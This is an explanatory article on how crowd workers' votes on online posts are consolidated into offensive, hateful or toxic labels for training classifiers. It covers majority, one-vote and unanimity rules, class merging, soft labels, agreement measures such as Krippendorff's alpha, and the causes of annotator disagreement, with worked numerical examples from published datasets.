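# How Crowd Votes Become "Offensive" Labels: Voting Rules, Merged Classes and Confidence Scores in Training Data for Offensive-Speech Classifiers

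## From crowd votes to a trained classifier

An offensive-speech classifier is a program that takes text and returns a number between 0 and 1, called the classifier score. A higher score means the text is more likely to be offensive. Programmers train the classifier on thousands of posts that people have already judged, instead of writing the rules by hand. These people are usually crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments. Several workers judge each post and often disagree. Label consolidation is any procedure that turns several annotators' votes on a post into the label used for training or testing.

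Publishers and platforms use such classifiers to sort comments. The New York Times and Vox Media, for example, built Perspective API into their comment systems. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, which will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers and language model developers have also used it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the service. In 50 of them, social scientists used it to measure the tone of online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter training text for language models, 61 to score what language models write, and 83 to compare with other classifiers. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), the Jigsaw manager Lucy Vasserman said that companies including Google,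 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their models or clean their training data.

### The chain from post to measurement

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) carried out every step from raw posts to published counts to find out how common personal attacks are on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. Personal attacks are a narrower category than offensive posts, but the steps are the same.

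The team started from 63 million comments written between 2004 and 2015. Workers found attacks in only 0.9% of 37,611 comments drawn at random, which leaves a classifier few examples to learn from. The team therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of these comments and 11.7% of the combined dataset, thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

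Most dataset builders enrich their samples in a similar way. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets and found that 73 had picked posts by keyword. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, chose search terms for the Twitter dataset OLID so that about 30% of the tweets would be offensive. They dropped the phrase "they are" after a trial in which only 5.9% of the tweets it found were offensive. The builder of a training set therefore partly decides its prevalence, the share of posts that are offensive under a stated rule.

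The Wikipedia workers saw each comment with the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and boxes for attacks on the recipient, attacks on a third party, quoted attacks, other attacks and no attack. The team had tried several phrasings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which workers agreed most. Workers also had to pass a ten-question test, and the team removed those who fell below 70% on test questions. At least ten people judged each comment, but agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Many projects collect far fewer votes. Zampieri and colleagues collected two per tweet, and a third when the first two differed, about 40% of the time.

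Wulczyn and colleagues combined the ten votes on each comment in two ways. The first was a majority vote, which gives a comment the label that more than half of its annotators chose. This produces a hard label, a single class without the individual votes. The second kept the vote share, the fraction of annotators who chose a given label, so a comment with seven out of ten votes for "attack" gets the soft label 0.7 attack and 0.3 not. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that Perspective's training labels are also vote shares, so three toxic votes out of ten make a label of 0.3. Hard labels are more common. Among the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 48 use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators, and nine throw out posts on which the annotators did not all agree.

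Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores lie close to the labels. The Wikipedia team measured the distance by cross-entropy,

H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ,

where y is the label, ŷ the classifier's output and i runs over the classes. Take the comment with seven votes out of ten, and write s for its attack score. With the hard label the loss is −log s, which keeps falling as s climbs towards 1. With the soft label it is −0.7 log s − 0.3 log(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 0.7. So the scores of the two classifiers mean different things. One estimates the probability that a majority would see an attack, the other the fraction of people who would.

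To count attacks, the Wikipedia team had to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as an attack. The choice is guided by precision and recall. Precision is the share of posts flagged by the classifier that carry the offensive label. Recall is the share of posts with the offensive label that the classifier flags. Their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), is high only when both are high. Raising the cut-off usually increases precision and lowers recall. The team chose 0.425, where both were 0.63. Precision and recall are equal only when there are as many false alarms as misses, so the number of flagged posts matches the number labeled offensive, even though more than a third of the flags are wrong.

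An average F1 can be misleading when the classes differ greatly in size. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for an early classifier of tweets. On hateful tweets alone, the classifier's precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. Hateful tweets made up only 5% of the data, so they had little effect on the average.

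In the last step, the classifier flagged 0.8% of 2.2 million Wikipedia comments from 2015 as attacks. It flagged 3.1% of comments by anonymous users and 0.5% of comments by registered users. Of the flagged comments, 11.3% were followed by a warning or a block within a week. The team divided this figure by the classifier's precision to estimate the rate for true attacks at 17.9%, assuming that no false alarm led to a sanction. A "true" attack here is a comment that most of about ten crowd workers would call an attack. A different rule for combining their votes would change the labels, and therefore the cut-off, the precision and each of these percentages.

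### What offensive, hateful, abusive and toxic mean

Offensive text is text that annotators find rude, insulting or vulgar. Hateful text attacks people because of a group they belong to, such as race, religion or gender. Toxic is an umbrella term for rude, disrespectful or hateful text. Jigsaw's definition adds that a toxic comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions let annotators label a comment toxic if it either is rude or is likely to have that effect. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for vulgar or profane text, which need not be hateful. Abusive is the least settled of the four terms. It often means strongly impolite or hurtful, which is nearly a synonym of offensive, but the organisers of a 2018 German competition reserved it for text that assigns someone a shameful group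 identity, which comes close to hateful.

Crowd workers have trouble with these distinctions even when they can see the definitions. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, offered five labels for inappropriate tweets: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. When 10 to 20 workers judged each of 88 such tweets, they seldom settled on one label, and the same tweets tended to get votes for both "offensive" and "abusive". The researchers dropped cyberbullying, which hardly anyone chose, and merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into a single class, but kept hateful separate. In a new trial with only abusive, hateful, normal and spam as options, at least four out of five workers agreed on almost 70% of the tweets. Having fewer choices makes agreement easier, so this improvement doesn't prove that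 the merged class is better. The class merging, or treatment of two or more labels as one, took place before anyone voted on the 80,000 tweets in the final dataset.

Datasets also differ on whether hateful posts count as offensive. In OLID, "offensive" covers any profanity, even when it has no target, as well as insults to ethnic or religious groups. Davidson and colleagues asked workers to choose between hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither, and told them that no single word, however offensive, determines the label. A tweet that insults an ethnic group is therefore offensive in OLID, but falls outside the offensive class in the Davidson data if the workers see it as hate speech.

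Researchers have not agreed on a hierarchy for the other terms either. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, compared 23 papers and found that they nested the terms in contradictory ways. For example, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, list toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while a project that merged the labels of 43 datasets made offence a type of toxicity. Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most public datasets are incompatible because their makers define equivalent concepts differently. Some datasets are also internally inconsistent. In a large set of Wikipedia comments where "obscene" was meant to be a subtype of "toxic", they found 317 comments labelled obscene but not toxic. Of the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues,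 23 came with no definition.

Later users of a dataset can change its classes again. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, had three workers sort each of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab into hateful, offensive or normal. The majority vote gave 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 7,814 normal posts. Two later studies merged these three classes into hate and non-hate. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) counts the offensive posts as hate, while *To Jev or Not?* (2026) counts them as non-hate. Based on the published totals, the same votes yield 59% hateful posts among those labelled under the first choice and 31% under the second.

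### Five posts under five rules

This invented example is small enough to work through each rule by hand. Five workers judge each of five posts and vote N (not offensive), O (offensive) or H (hateful). Post A gets NNNNN, post B OOOOH, post C NNNOO, post D NNOOH and post E NHHHO.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for O or H suffices | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 of 5 |
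| Merge H into O, then take the majority | no | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Vote on three classes, drop ties, then merge | no | yes | no | discarded | yes | 2 of 4 |
| Merge H into O, then require unanimity | no | yes | no | no | no | 1 of 5 |
| Count only hateful majorities | no | no | no | no | yes | 1 of 5 |

Post D's outcome depends on whether the classes are merged before or after the vote. Three of its five workers objected to it, so if O and H are merged first, it is labelled offensive by three votes to two. If the classes are still separate during the vote, N and O tie at two votes each and the post drops out. Real datasets contain such ties. In HateXplain, 919 posts received one vote for each of the three classes, and Mathew and colleagues left them out of their analysis. With more votes per post, a plurality vote can settle some of these cases, since it gives a post its most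 frequent label even if fewer than half the workers chose it. In the final dataset of Founta and colleagues, about 7.5% of tweets got their label from two votes out of five.

Post B passes the unanimity test only because of the merger. All five workers objected to it, but one chose H, so no single class has all five votes. Post E fails the same test because one worker dissented, though three called it hateful. The last two rules give the same prevalence, one post in five, but they select different posts.

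The voting rule also changes a classifier's test scores. Suppose a classifier flags B, D and E. Against labels from the merged majority, its precision and recall are both 1. If the test labels require unanimity, recall is still 1, but two of the three flags are false positives, so precision falls to 0.33 and F1 to 0.5. If one vote is enough, precision is 1, but the classifier has missed C, so recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.86.

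These posts were chosen because the rules label them differently. In a real collection, posts like A and B might be so common that the choice of rule hardly matters, and a few changed labels might have little effect on a classifier trained on thousands of posts. But disputed posts can be common. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of HateXplain's 15,383 training posts. A classifier they trained on majority labels was right on about 80% of the undisputed test posts and 58% of the disputed ones. HateXplain's makers collected its posts using lists of offensive words, so ordinary traffic probably contains a smaller share of hard cases. Which differences between the rules remain in real data and in trained models?

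## What low agreement means and where it comes from

Voting rules give different labels only to disputed posts, so the choice of rule matters more when annotators disagree often. The reasons for disagreement also matter, because overruling a dissenting vote corrects a mistake if the annotator clicked the wrong box, but discards an opinion if the annotator found the post less insulting than the others did. Both cases appear in the data as a single dissenting vote.

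### Agreement beyond chance

Raw percentage agreement is the share of posts to which two annotators give the same label. It can look high when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators judge 100 posts:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First annotator doesn't | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 88 = 92 posts, so raw agreement is 92%. But both flagged only four of the 12 posts that at least one of them flagged.

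Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance would produce anyway. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the expected agreement, Pₑ, which the annotators would reach if each flagged as many posts as before but picked them at random. Both would then flag 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the posts, and neither would flag 0.92 × 0.92 = 84.64%. Together these make an expected agreement of 85.3%, and kappa is

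κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46.

The annotators' agreement is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had flagged 50 posts instead of eight, and they had again disagreed on eight in total, raw agreement would still be 92%, but expected agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.84.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

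Dₒ is how often two votes on the same post differ, and Dₑ is how often two votes drawn at random from the whole collection differ. In the example, 16 of the 200 votes are flags, so two random votes differ 14.8% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.08/0.148, again about 0.46. *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) explains that alpha, unlike Cohen's kappa, works with any number of annotators and with missing votes. Alpha therefore suits crowd work, where different people judge different posts. Fleiss' kappa is another coefficient for more than two annotators.

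Real categories can be much rarer than 8%. In *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese* (2020), Leite, Silva and colleagues had three volunteers judge each of the 21,000 tweets in a dataset called ToLD-Br. Of the 138 tweets that at least one volunteer marked as racist, only six were marked as racist by all three. Even so, the average pair of volunteers gave the same answer about racism on 99.6% of tweets, because almost no tweet received a vote for it.

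Two sets of labels can also have similar raw agreement and very different alphas. In *HateModerate* (2023), annotators checked whether example sentences matched platforms' rules on hate speech. They agreed on 89.6% of the hateful examples (alpha 0.52) and 91.2% of the non-hateful ones (alpha 0.81).

A drawback of correcting for chance is that alpha then depends on the mix of posts. In *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (2019), alpha for English comments was ten points lower on LGBT topics than on migrants. The annotators agreed about equally often on both topics, but chance agreement was higher on the LGBT comments. A dataset builder can therefore raise alpha by adding offensive posts to a sample, even if no one judges more consistently.

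Alpha also depends on how much each difference between labels counts. In *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), annotators graded comments from 0 (no sexism) to 4. Alpha was 0.36 when any two different grades counted as a full disagreement, and 0.64 when neighbouring grades counted as a smaller one. Merging grades 1 to 4 into a single class gave 0.60. The votes were the same each time, so much of the disagreement was about how sexist a comment was rather than whether it was sexist at all.

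### Agreement in published datasets

Most published agreement values for offensive speech are moderate. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates an alpha of 0.42 for HateXplain, slightly below the 0.46 that the dataset's makers reported, and gives 0.75 for HateBRXplain, a set of Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) reports 0.38 for German tweets about refugees that its researchers labelled themselves.

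| Dataset | Question | Annotators per post | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Wulczyn and colleagues) | Does it contain a personal attack or harassment? | at least 10 crowd workers | 0.45 |
| HateXplain (Mathew and colleagues) | Is it hateful, offensive or normal? | 3 crowd workers | 0.46, or 0.42 in the 2026 calculation |
| ToLD-Br (Leite and colleagues) | Which of six kinds of offence does it contain, if any? | 3 university volunteers | 0.48 to 0.68, mean 0.55 |
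| German refugee tweets (Ross and colleagues) | Is it hate speech? | 2 researchers | 0.38 |
| HateBRXplain (Muscato and colleagues) | Is it offensive? | 2 experts | 0.75 |

*Stay on Topic, Please* (2021) gives a common scale for kappa, on which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate. Ross and colleagues note that Krippendorff recommended a stricter minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm. His standard is meant for research in which one annotator could replace another without changing the result. Only HateBRXplain passes even the lower threshold, and it differs from the others in topic, number of classes and expertise, so no single difference explains its higher score. Typical values have not risen much since 2017. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorting tweets into hate, offensive and neutral reached a Fleiss' kappa of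 0.50.

ToLD-Br's apparent lead over HateXplain may come from how agreement was calculated. Its mean of 0.55 averages six categories, from 0.48 for racism to 0.68 for hostility to LGBTQ people. Leite and colleagues also published how many tweets got one, two or three votes in each category. If each category is treated as a yes-or-no question, those counts give an alpha of 0.25 for racism and a mean of 0.34 across the categories.

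Davidson and colleagues report a much higher figure of 92% for their tweets. CrowdFlower, the platform whose workers labelled the tweets, supplied this agreement score, which is not comparable with kappa or alpha. Workers unanimously chose "hate speech" for 1.3% of tweets, "offensive" for 53% and "neither" for 11.8%, a total of only about 66%. If every tweet had exactly three votes, two workers labelling the same tweet agreed about 77% of the time.

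### Careless work

An agreement coefficient measures how much annotators disagree but not why. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Sandri and colleagues that traced disagreement to sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. The study found that subjectivity was the most common cause of disagreement about offensive language. The wording and layout of the question also affect annotators' answers.

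Crowd projects try to screen out careless workers, but a lot of disagreement remains after screening. Wulczyn and colleagues used test questions that removed only about the worst 2% of workers. Mathew and colleagues required workers to have a 95% approval rate and 5,000 approved tasks, gave 621 workers a trial and kept 253. Agreement was still only moderate in both projects.

Training can reduce disagreement. For *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021), annotators with at least four weeks of training and a detailed codebook relabelled tweets from a crowdsourced dataset. Their kappa was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the original crowd labels, even though their task was harder. Some of the crowd's disagreement was therefore probably avoidable. But even professionals disagree, and Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite a kappa of 0.46 between two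 content moderators.

The most direct evidence of why annotators disagree comes from *ToxiREX* (2026), whose annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into errors, compatible answers and subjective differences. They had initially chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that an annotator read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid. The annotators may have undercounted their errors, because people may prefer to call a mistake an interpretation.

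Workers can also agree on a label that experts reject, and agreement coefficients don't measure this. In *On the Interaction between Annotation Quality and Classifier Performance* (2021), Lopez Long, O'Neil and Kübler reread 3,456 news comments that crowd workers had labelled abusive, and upheld 1,581 of the labels, or 46%. They classed most of the others as argumentative, which covers criticism that doesn't insult a person or group. But the two groups used different definitions. The crowd had followed Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, while the researchers used a new scheme designed to separate abuse from harmless swearing and argument. The researchers also reread only comments labelled abusive, so they could not find abuse that the crowd had missed.

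HateXplain probably contains errors too. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, analysed their classifier's predictions and identified 335 test posts with problematic labels. Leaving these posts out raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.81. They acknowledge that some of the labels may reflect legitimate disagreement. Because they found the posts through the classifier's predictions, the rise in accuracy is only weak evidence that the labels were wrong.

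### Missing context

Annotators cannot judge some posts from the text alone. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) points out, for example, that whether a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it. Dataset builders usually hide the writer's name and leave out the conversation, so annotators have to guess the context. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists differences in these guesses as a separate source of disagreement.

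Giving annotators context can change their votes. Lopez Long and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which untrained annotators were more likely to label posts in African American English as abusive. Prompting them to consider the writer's dialect and race reduced this bias.

Still, missing context cannot be the only cause of low agreement. Ross and colleagues removed the posts that most obviously needed context by keeping only original German tweets without links or pictures and discarding by hand those that were hard to understand. Six researchers who knew the usual definitions of hate speech then labelled the remaining 541 tweets, two to a tweet, and their alpha was 0.38 (see table).

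### The wording and layout of the question

Ross and colleagues next tested whether a definition would help. They asked 56 people to judge 20 tweets. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale.

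Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and showing people the definition did not consistently raise it. But the definition did change some answers. People who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for people who didn't. They also gave the same answer to the hate speech and ban questions in all but 18 of 500 cases. Twitter had written the definition as a rule about what users may not post, so these people may have assumed that anything matching it should be banned.

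Although individuals disagreed, the two groups ranked the tweets similarly. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.90 between the groups. An average over 25 or 31 people can be fairly stable even when any two of them often disagree. Most training sets have only a few votes per post, so their averages are much less stable.

The layout of the labeling task matters even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson data and randomly assigned 917 new annotators to one of five layouts. Each tweet received three votes in each layout, and annotators could call a tweet both hateful and offensive.

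| Layout | Votes for offensive | Votes for hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hateful for all tweets, then offensive for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive for all tweets, then hateful for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Showing both classes on a single screen produced the fewest votes for each class. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common because it takes the fewest clicks. They suggest that some annotators ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing both classes together made them think more about the difference. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. When annotators went through all their tweets once for each class, each class got more votes if its question came first, perhaps because the annotators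 were tired by the second round.

Annotators were assigned to layouts at random, so these gaps are good evidence that layout changes the votes. The gaps may be smaller in other collections, because Kern and colleagues deliberately included many disputed tweets. Earlier annotators had been unanimous on only 36% of the tweets in this sample, compared with about 66% of the full Davidson data.

The researchers also took the most frequent answer for each tweet in each layout and compared these labels between pairs of layouts. Alpha was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive labels and 0.48 to 0.60 for hateful ones. Layout accounts for only part of these differences, because different people voted for each layout, and three new votes would often change a label even under the same layout.

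The layout had a modest effect on classifiers. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on the votes from each layout and tested it on votes from all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.77 for offensive language after training on single-screen votes and 0.79 to 0.80 after training on the others. Classifiers did no better when tested on votes from the layout they were trained on.

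Overlapping classes also create disagreement, as in the trial by Founta and colleagues. In ToLD-Br, volunteers often chose "insult" and "obscene" for the same tweet, and the two classes shared six of their ten most frequent words. Such votes count as disagreement within each category, even if everyone found the tweet offensive.

Labels from language models also depend on how the task is designed. For *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. A model's labels barely changed when it repeated the task under the same design (median kappa 0.91), but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The median kappa between the models and the human majority was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much between designs for the models as between layouts for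 people, and the share labelled hateful varied 1.9 times as much, although the designs and layouts were not identical. Asking the offensive and hateful questions together lowered the share labelled offensive by 6.0 percentage points among people but raised it by 2.7 among the models, so a layout tested on people may affect a model's labels differently.

### Different thresholds for the same content

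Two people can read a post the same way and still disagree about whether it is bad enough to count as offensive or hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that this explains much of the disagreement in HateXplain. They report that 48.7% of training posts are disputed, but this excludes the 919 posts that received three different votes. When those are included, about half of the whole dataset is disputed.

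Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405, or 42.6%, are split only between hateful and offensive. The abstract applies this percentage to all disagreement in HateXplain, but it comes from the test set alone. The other 545 disputed posts have at least one vote for "normal", so their annotators disagreed about whether the post was objectionable at all. Merging hateful and offensive would settle the 405 but leave the 545, about 28% of the test set, disputed. In 278 of these, only one of the three annotators objected to the post. In the other 267, two did.

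Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of posts with an offensive majority, compared with 50.5% of hateful posts and 35.5% of normal ones. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators draw the line between offence and hate in different places. That is plausible, but offensive is also the middle of the three classes, so a dissenter can judge an offensive post to be either normal or hateful. The other two classes each border only one class. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if annotators were equally unsure about both boundaries.

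The researchers then looked at the words that annotators had highlighted to justify a label. If careless reading caused the disagreement, people who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. They measured overlap as the number of words both people highlighted divided by the number that either highlighted. In posts split between hateful and offensive, the average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still disagreed on the label.

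This fits the idea of different thresholds, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights after the vote and asked people to justify the final label rather than their own. They could not always get the original annotators to do this. Many posts also contain an obvious slur or insult, which even a careless reader would probably highlight.

Three votes per post cannot show which cause produced a split. Suppose all attentive readers would agree on every post, but each vote has a 10% chance of being a slip. Three votes would then split on 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27% of posts, almost the same as the 28% still disputed in HateXplain after merging. Real slips are probably not spread so evenly, but the counts alone cannot rule out slips as the cause. Three matching votes don't establish a consensus either. If the public is evenly divided over a post, three randomly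 chosen people will agree a quarter of the time.

Muhumuza and colleagues accept that a two-to-one split may come from one person misreading the post. HateXplain also lacks information about its annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers could not check whether dissenters had anything in common. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends recording annotators' backgrounds and collecting repeated judgments. An annotator who judges the same post again some weeks later will probably not repeat a random mistake, but should vote the same way if the original disagreement came from a different threshold for what counts as offensive.

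## Voting rules: one vote, a majority, or everyone

Someone has to turn a split vote into a label, whether the split comes from a mistake or a real difference of opinion. When annotators choose between only two labels, offensive and not offensive, most voting rules label a post offensive if at least k of its n annotators call it offensive. With three annotators, one such vote is enough if k = 1, a majority is needed if k = 2, and all three must call the post offensive if k = 3.

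To see how much k matters, take a single post and let p be the share of all possible annotators who would flag it. If the n people who judge the post are a random draw from this pool, the probability that it gets the offensive label is

P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i annotators out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i annotators flag the post.

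Suppose 30% of possible annotators would flag a post and three people judge it. The probability that nobody flags it is 0.7³ = 0.343, so the post gets the offensive label 65.7% of the time if one vote is enough. Exactly two people flag it with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, and all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The post therefore gets the label 21.6% of the time under a majority rule and 2.7% of the time under unanimity. The table gives the same calculation for other posts.

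| Share who would flag the post | One vote of three | Two of three | Three of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

With three annotators per post, if one vote is enough, more than a quarter of the posts that only 10% of people object to get labeled offensive. If the vote must be unanimous, the label is missing from more than a quarter of the posts that 90% of people object to. This can happen without any annotator making a mistake. A majority rule also leaves the label partly to chance, since a post that 70% of people would leave alone is still labeled offensive about one time in five.

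### Ties, pluralities and experts

An even number of votes can end in a tie. With two classes, the tie-breaking rule sets k, the number of votes needed to label a tweet offensive. If four annotators split evenly, counting the tie as offensive means k = 2, and counting it as not offensive means k = 3. *Can we get smarter than majority vote?* (Shin and Schoenauer Sebag, 2022), a study of abusive tweets at Twitter, counted ties as abusive. Collecting a third vote only when the first two differ, as was done for OLID, avoids ties. With two classes, this gives the same labels as collecting three votes on every tweet, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree.

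With three or more classes, a post may have no majority label even if the number of votes is odd. A plurality vote, which picks the most frequent label, settles some of these cases, but two labels can still tie for first place. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, list the usual remedies of discarding the post or picking one of the tied labels at random. They also tried taking the mildest tied label, the most severe, or the average, all of which require classes ordered by severity. Their six classes run from 0 (no hate speech) to 5 (threats). Averaging can produce a label nobody chose. For example, a tie between class 1 (discrimination) and class 5 becomes class 3, which covers using a group's name as an insult.

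Wang and colleagues found 27 datasets that bring in extra annotators to settle disputed posts and eight that settle them in meetings. An expert's ruling often matches the majority vote. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024) compared the two in EDOS, a set of 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit with three votes each. The majority and expert labels agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a post was sexist, and 84.4% of the time when the choice was among 11 kinds of sexism. Expert adjudication therefore matters most for fine distinctions, where the labels also depend most on one person's views.

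### The same votes counted differently

Published vote counts show how these rules affect whole collections. Leite and colleagues counted the toxic tweets in ToLD-Br, a set of 21,000 Brazilian tweets with three votes each, under all three values of k. The German collection RP-Crowd allows the same comparison with five votes per comment. Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (*RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, 2021) asked crowd workers whether each of 85,000 reader comments from the newspaper Rheinische Post was fit to publish.

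| Votes needed | Toxic tweets in ToLD-Br | Rejected comments in RP-Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,255 (44.1%) | 28,833 (33.9%) |
| 2 | 4,424 (21.1%) | 11,193 (13.2%) |
| 3 | 1,490 (7.1%) | 4,516 (5.3%) |
| 4 | – | 1,628 (1.9%) |
| 5 | – | 419 (0.5%) |

In ToLD-Br, the share of tweets labelled toxic is six times as high under the one-vote rule as under unanimity. Leite and colleagues chose one vote for their experiments, reasoning that if a post makes anyone uncomfortable, a classifier should flag it as toxic to some degree. They considered the rule useful for a classifier that alerts human moderators, but risky for one that removes posts by itself. They expected a classifier trained on unanimous labels to flag only obvious offence. The drawback of their choice is that 4,831 of the 9,255 toxic tweets, or 52%, were labelled toxic because of a single volunteer's vote.

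It is unclear how Leite and colleagues counted toxic tweets when they required two or three votes. They describe unanimity as all three volunteers choosing the same one of the six categories. Under that rule, at most 1,253 tweets could be toxic, the sum of the unanimous tweets in each category, but they report 1,490. At least 237 tweets must have counted as toxic without three votes for any one category. The researchers may have pooled the votes, so that two for "obscene" and one for "insult" made three for "toxic", but they do not say so clearly. The one-vote count of 9,255 is the same either way, because one vote in any category is enough.

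The 28,833 RP-Crowd comments that Assenmacher and colleagues describe as rejected by only one worker must include every comment with at least one rejection. Workers unanimously accepted another 56,167, and the two numbers add up to exactly 85,000, the size of the dataset. With this reading, the counts give an alpha of 0.20, close to the reported 0.19.

The newspaper's own moderators had blocked 7,141 of these comments, so each rule can be compared with their decisions. Requiring only one crowd vote selects 4,634 of the blocked comments (65%), a majority of three selects 1,516 (21%), and unanimity selects 211 (3%). But the share of selected comments that the moderators had blocked rises as the rule gets stricter, from 16% of those with at least one rejection to 34% of those with at least three and 50% of those with five. The moderators' decisions can't be treated as the correct answers either.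 Assenmacher and colleagues note that moderators often know which accounts to watch, and both groups could reject a comment for reasons other than abuse, such as advertising.

One-vote rules also give unusually strict annotators a lot of power. The typical RP-Crowd worker rejected about one comment in ten, but one worker rejected 85%. Workers could judge up to 1,000 comments each, so this person alone could have put as many as 850 in the rejected class. Under a majority rule, that worker would need two others to agree each time. A unanimity rule lets one very lenient worker keep a comment out of the class.

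### What more annotators change

The same rule can produce different labels in datasets with different numbers of votes. If nine people instead of three judge the post that 30% of people would flag, the chance of an offensive label rises from 65.7% to 96% when one vote is enough, but falls from 21.6% to 9.9% under a majority rule and from 2.7% to 0.002% under unanimity. As the number of annotators grows, the one-vote rule labels almost every post offensive and unanimity almost none. Only the majority rule produces labels that increasingly match the view of most of the pool. A cut-off stated as a vote share, such as one third, is therefore easier to compare across datasets than a fixed number of votes.

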